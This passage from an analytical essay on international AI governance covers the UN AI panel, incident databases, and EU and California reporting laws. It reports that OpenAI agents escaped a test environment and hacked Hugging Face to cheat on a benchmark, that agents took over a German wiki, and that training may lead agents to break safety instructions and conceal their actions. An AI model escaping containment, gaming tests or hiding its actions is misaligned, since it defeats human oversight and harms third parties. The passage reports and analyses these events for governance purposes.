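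Another complaint concerned the report's definition of AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compared it with the OECD's 2019 definition, in which AI systems pursue "human-defined objectives". The panel defines AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or the people who set them. Salvaggio argued that such language hides responsibility. When the panel writes that chatbots have developed sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users, it leaves out the companies that trained the chatbots in ways that encouraged it and then released them.

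Elsewhere in the report, however, the panel says that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release, and Salvaggio himself quotes a passage that attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. At the launch, Bengio told journalists that people develop AI under rules and incentives that societies can change. The fault therefore seems to lie more in the drafting than in the panel's view. Still, governments tend to copy definitions into their laws, and they would copy this fault too.

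### Bengio's two reports

Bengio leads both of the world's main scientific assessments of AI. He has ultimate responsibility for the International AI Safety Report, while at the UN he shares the chair with Ressa and needs the agreement of a panel that includes a philosopher, physicists and specialists in children's rights. Having him lead both makes it easier to divide the work sensibly, but it also means the two assessments are not fully independent. The panel cites the safety report repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma, so a government that finds the same warning in both should not count it twice.

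Some critics think Bengio's influence goes further. Salvaggio sees his concern with existential risk in the definition of AI. Tucker and colleagues wrote, without naming anyone, that the report's emphasis on the most advanced AI and on catastrophe mirrors the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They did not doubt those members' integrity, but they complained that the panel had not explained how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers could not tell whether the emphasis reflected considered judgment or just who happened to be on the panel. The panel could answer this fairly easily by publishing its method, as Britain's representative had urged on the day of the appointments.

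### Employers and donors

Four of the 40 members work for large American technology companies: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. Oweke doubts that the UN can protect the panel from the industry's influence under these conditions. Ukraine abstained in February over a similar concern about Russia's nominee, Andrei Neznamov, who is a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank.

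In the panel's defence, its members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, each of the four companies has only one seat, and every member must disclose conflicts of interest. Company researchers also understand systems that outsiders rarely see, which is a practical reason to include them. But in July Tucker and colleagues could find no published declarations of individual members' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, whereas the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. The GAIO proposal called for "maximum transparency" about real and perceived conflicts, which is closer to the European agency's practice than to the IPCC's.

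The panel's funding raises the same question. The panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. Tucker and his co-authors noted that the panel does not state the amounts or conditions. They stressed that they had no evidence of capture, and proposed that donors pay into a common pool so that nobody could link any government to a particular report. They also wanted a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat, which the UN's technology office coordinates. The panel says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and the findings need no UN review or approval.

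### A brief within weeks

In October 2025, before the panel had any members, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a sceptical article about it. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* argued that international bodies that work by consensus are badly suited to a fast-changing technology and are unlikely to respond in time to a crisis.

The first thematic brief, on how OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face, is the best test of that prediction so far. The intrusion took place between May and July, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), and the panel published its assessment on 21 September, seven to twelve weeks after the breach ended. If the panel could publish only annual reports, governments would have had to wait until May 2027. The brief fits the GAIO proposal's call for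 "quick assessments of new developments".

The panel found that the obvious lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring either. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure could spread across borders.

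The panel saved time partly by releasing an "advance unedited version" as world leaders gathered in New York. Oweke had already observed that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. A two-stage process can ease this trade-off between speed and scrutiny. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that working groups publish urgent reports first as preliminary drafts and later in final form.

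Three of the Umeå researchers, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), then criticised the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They asked why the panel had picked this incident before all others, and argued that it treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about AI models and so sidelined the companies' legal liability. The panel did acknowledge the neglected security, and it pointed to incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine as practices to adapt. The two explanations are compatible, since a company can be careless with a model that has learned to break its instructions. But the choice of emphasis affects whether governments turn first to liability law or to research on training methods.

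The panel has shown that it can work quickly. This doesn't resolve AEI's other doubt, that the UN cannot enforce anything, but the panel was never meant to resolve it.

### From evidence to rules

Under the GAIO proposal, an annual report would "orchestrate global debate". The UN has given that job to the Global Dialogue, which is open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the preliminary report came out, so delegations had little time to study the evidence before they discussed it. The resolution gives the Dialogue at most two days a year and asks its co-chairs, initially El Salvador and Estonia, to write a summary. Governments do not have to agree on anything, though the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, must consult them to find "common understandings"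 on the priorities for international AI governance.

At the close of a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, hosted by the UN and Barbados, Guterres urged member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He said countries needed a shared understanding of emerging risks, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The panel can help with the shared understanding, but the other two would need new arrangements with companies and governments.

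Political interest has grown. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week, up from three in 2017. But the summit's declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mainly called for more investment in AI capacity in developing countries, which has far fewer opponents than oversight of the leading companies. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). His successor will have to persuade the United States, which objected even to the UN assessing AI, to let the UN help manage the risks.

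## What became of the incident database, the registry and the other tasks?

Neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN panel keeps raw records. Other bodies now do parts of that work. At least one of them, the OECD's expert group on AI incidents, did not get the idea from Mulgan's group, since it dates from January 2023, six months before the GAIO proposal. The Carnegie Council, which published Mulgan and colleagues, notes that Adam Day, head of the Geneva office of the UN University's policy research centre, referred to the proposal in his 2024 book *The Forever Crisis*.

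### Incident lists built from the news

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is the nearest thing to the proposed database. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and picks out about 1,000 events that involve AI. OpenAI's language models sort these into incidents, in which AI led to actual harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. (The page gives the daily total as about 10 in one place and 30 in another.) Another OpenAI model then uses three of the articles to write a title, a summary and labels such as the type of harm. The OECD does not verify the result. It acknowledges that the news covers only some of the world's incidents, and the monitor will miss any accident that a company keeps secret.

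When the OECD launched a trial version of the monitor, it wrote that the world still needed a central repository for all incidents and a shared method of reporting them. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) supplied the reporting method. The Global Partnership on AI, which the GAIO proposal had overlooked, approved the framework in December 2024. The framework is close to the standard form that the proposal had asked for.

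The form has 29 items, of which seven are mandatory:

- a title
- a description
- the AI system's link to the incident
- the person reporting it
- supporting material
- severity
- the type of harm

The names of the system and its developer are optional, as is an item on whether the training data played a part. The framework has no item on how the system was evaluated, although an older OECD classification scheme that Perset and her co-authors drew on covers evaluation methods. Mulgan's group had wanted every report to include information on both training and evaluation. The framework is not binding, so countries can adopt it, change it or ignore it. The OECD is still developing the process that would let people submit incidents directly.

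An independent project, the AI Incident Database, relies on human editors instead. Anyone can submit a case, including a near miss. The database's numbering had almost reached 1,700 by September 2026.

### What the records hold on the Hugging Face breach

The OpenAI breach that prompted the UN panel's first brief is a good test of these records, because it was serious and the press covered it heavily. The OECD has two entries for it, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, and *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), dated 28 July. This is probably because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, then tends to treat new coverage as a separate event. The summaries also conflict. According to the first, nobody stole customer data, but the second lists "data exfiltration" among the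 harms. If the OECD still uses the models named in its methodology, OpenAI's models wrote both summaries.

The AI Incident Database's entry for *Incident 1604* is much better, with links to 12 reports and a timeline that runs to late September. The table compares each source's information on the items Mulgan's group wanted.

| | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| System | Models "including GPT-5.6 Sol" in one entry, "ChatGPT" in the other | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unidentified pre-release model |
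| Purpose and use | Internal testing | Internal test of hacking ability, using a benchmark called ExploitGym |
| Training | Nothing | Nothing |
| Evaluation | The models hacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test | How the models got out of the test environment and reached the test solutions, but no scores |

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Neither record mentions this, though it matters a good deal for judging the evaluation. The date is also uncertain. The database's editors inferred 11 July from Hugging Face's account, whereas Global Issues described an intrusion that lasted from May to July.

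A reader can therefore fill in the purpose and use and part of the evaluation, but nothing about training. This is probably close to the best case, because OpenAI published its own account and outside researchers later reconstructed what the agents had done, and most incidents won't be documented that thoroughly.

### Reports that developers must file

Developers know much of what the news leaves out, and two laws now require some of them to report it. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching this duty, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), an article for a compliance training firm.

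The weak point is the definition of a "serious" incident, which covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, among other things. Uncontrolled AI agents on the internet often cause none of these. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think that the Act covered that breach but may not cover future ones.

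OpenAI also filed a report about a German website that thousands of its agents allegedly took over in May, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Hennis doubts that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages met the legal test. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* revealed that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Companies' own choices therefore seem to partly determine what reaches the AI Office.

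A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, fills some of the gap. Signatories agree to consider near misses when they reassess risks, whereas the Act never mentions near misses. But Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the code's reporting deadlines don't cover events like the wiki takeover. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considers near-miss reporting and voluntary channels alongside mandatory thresholds. AI needs both near-miss reporting and voluntary channels, because an agent that escapes a test without doing damage can reveal as much about a model as one that causes damage.

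California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is narrower still. As passed in 2025, it requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face breach fell outside the law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake. OpenAI apparently agrees, since in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect how California carries out the law to affect AI governance around the world. Their group includes Tino Cuéllar, who co-signed Suleyman's proposal in 2023.

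Courts and investigators may reveal more than the reporting rules do. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the breach. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, though lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor, which would give the monitor a source other than the news.

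For now, the public lists lack inside information, which some regulators receive but don't publish. The Commission would not even say when it received OpenAI's report on the wiki. A government outside Europe and California learns about an incident from the press, much as its citizens do.

### Registries and access to models

No global registry of important AI systems exists, but the EU and China each require some systems to be registered. The EU AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a welfare payment. Public authorities must register their use of such systems, so the database should cover an algorithm like Rotterdam's. It would leave out most social media feeds, which the Act does not class as high-risk. China, by contrast, has since 2022 required companies to file details of recommendation algorithms that can sway public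 opinion, and it later extended the requirement to generative AI. The Chinese authorities publish lists of these filings. The system serves political control as well as safety, so another government might hesitate to copy it.

Neither scheme ranks systems by either of the proposal's main measures, which were the number of people affected and the hours those people spend with a system. Companies could supply these figures fairly easily, and the figures would help governments decide which systems to examine first.

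The closest international equivalent to the registry is a reporting scheme that grew out of the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. Developers can voluntarily report how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes their reports. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* is the first in a series of analyses of reports submitted under the scheme's second version. The reports make companies easier to compare, but they describe a company's practices rather than listing its systems, and a company with something to hide can choose not to report.

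Access to models has advanced further, though only for a few governments. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it depends on the companies' cooperation. The EU's AI Office can demand access under the AI Act to evaluate a general-purpose model. Most countries have neither the legal power nor the staff to do the same. Independent researchers have no general right of access in Britain or the EU.

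### Shared data and help with laws

Pooling data on the industry is the task that least needs a new body. Stanford's AI Index, which Mulgan's group hoped to build on, still gathers yearly figures on research, investment and use. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks notable models and the computing power behind them. The OECD covers policy. Its online navigator draws on more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, and includes an entry for the OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* (2025).

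The OECD also measures AI use, and found that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025 (cited in Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*). A minister can now find most of the basic facts in an afternoon. But these sources use different definitions, and they cover only what companies disclose or outsiders can estimate.

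Governments can get policy examples and advice. The OECD's AI Policy Toolkit helps a country map its existing policies, set priorities and look at what others have done. UNESCO helps governments assess how ready they are to put its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics into practice. The UN panel does no drafting. This help falls short of the model laws in the GAIO proposal, and a small country still has to turn the examples into legal text by itself.

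### Whistleblowers and the public

Mulgan's group wanted to reward whistleblowers, but the schemes in California and the EU protect them without paying a reward. California's SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic dangers, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has had an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025.

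The AI Incident Database excerpts a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about security worries months before the models went rogue, and that the executives ignored them. An internal channel is of little use if managers don't act on what employees report. Protection helps people who have already decided to speak to outsiders, but a reward might persuade someone who stands to lose a very well-paid job. A regulator that can impose fines, such as the Commission, could fund rewards more easily than an observatory.

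The proposal's other innovation was public input. Its two authors from the Collective Intelligence Project pursued part of this there. In 2023 the project worked with Anthropic to have about 1,000 Americans help write a set of principles for a language model. It later began Global Dialogues, a series of surveys of roughly 1,000 people per round, across dozens of countries, about their hopes and fears for AI. A sample of that size can show broad patterns, but it includes too few people from most countries to reveal much about any one of them.

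The surveys also differ in purpose from the proposal, in which Mulgan and colleagues wanted the public to help spot new capabilities as they emerged. A survey of attitudes is poorly suited to that. The UN panel could cite such surveys as evidence, since it synthesises existing research, but this would not let people report what they had seen an AI system do. The AI Incident Database comes closer, because anyone who has seen a system go wrong can submit the case for its editors to check.
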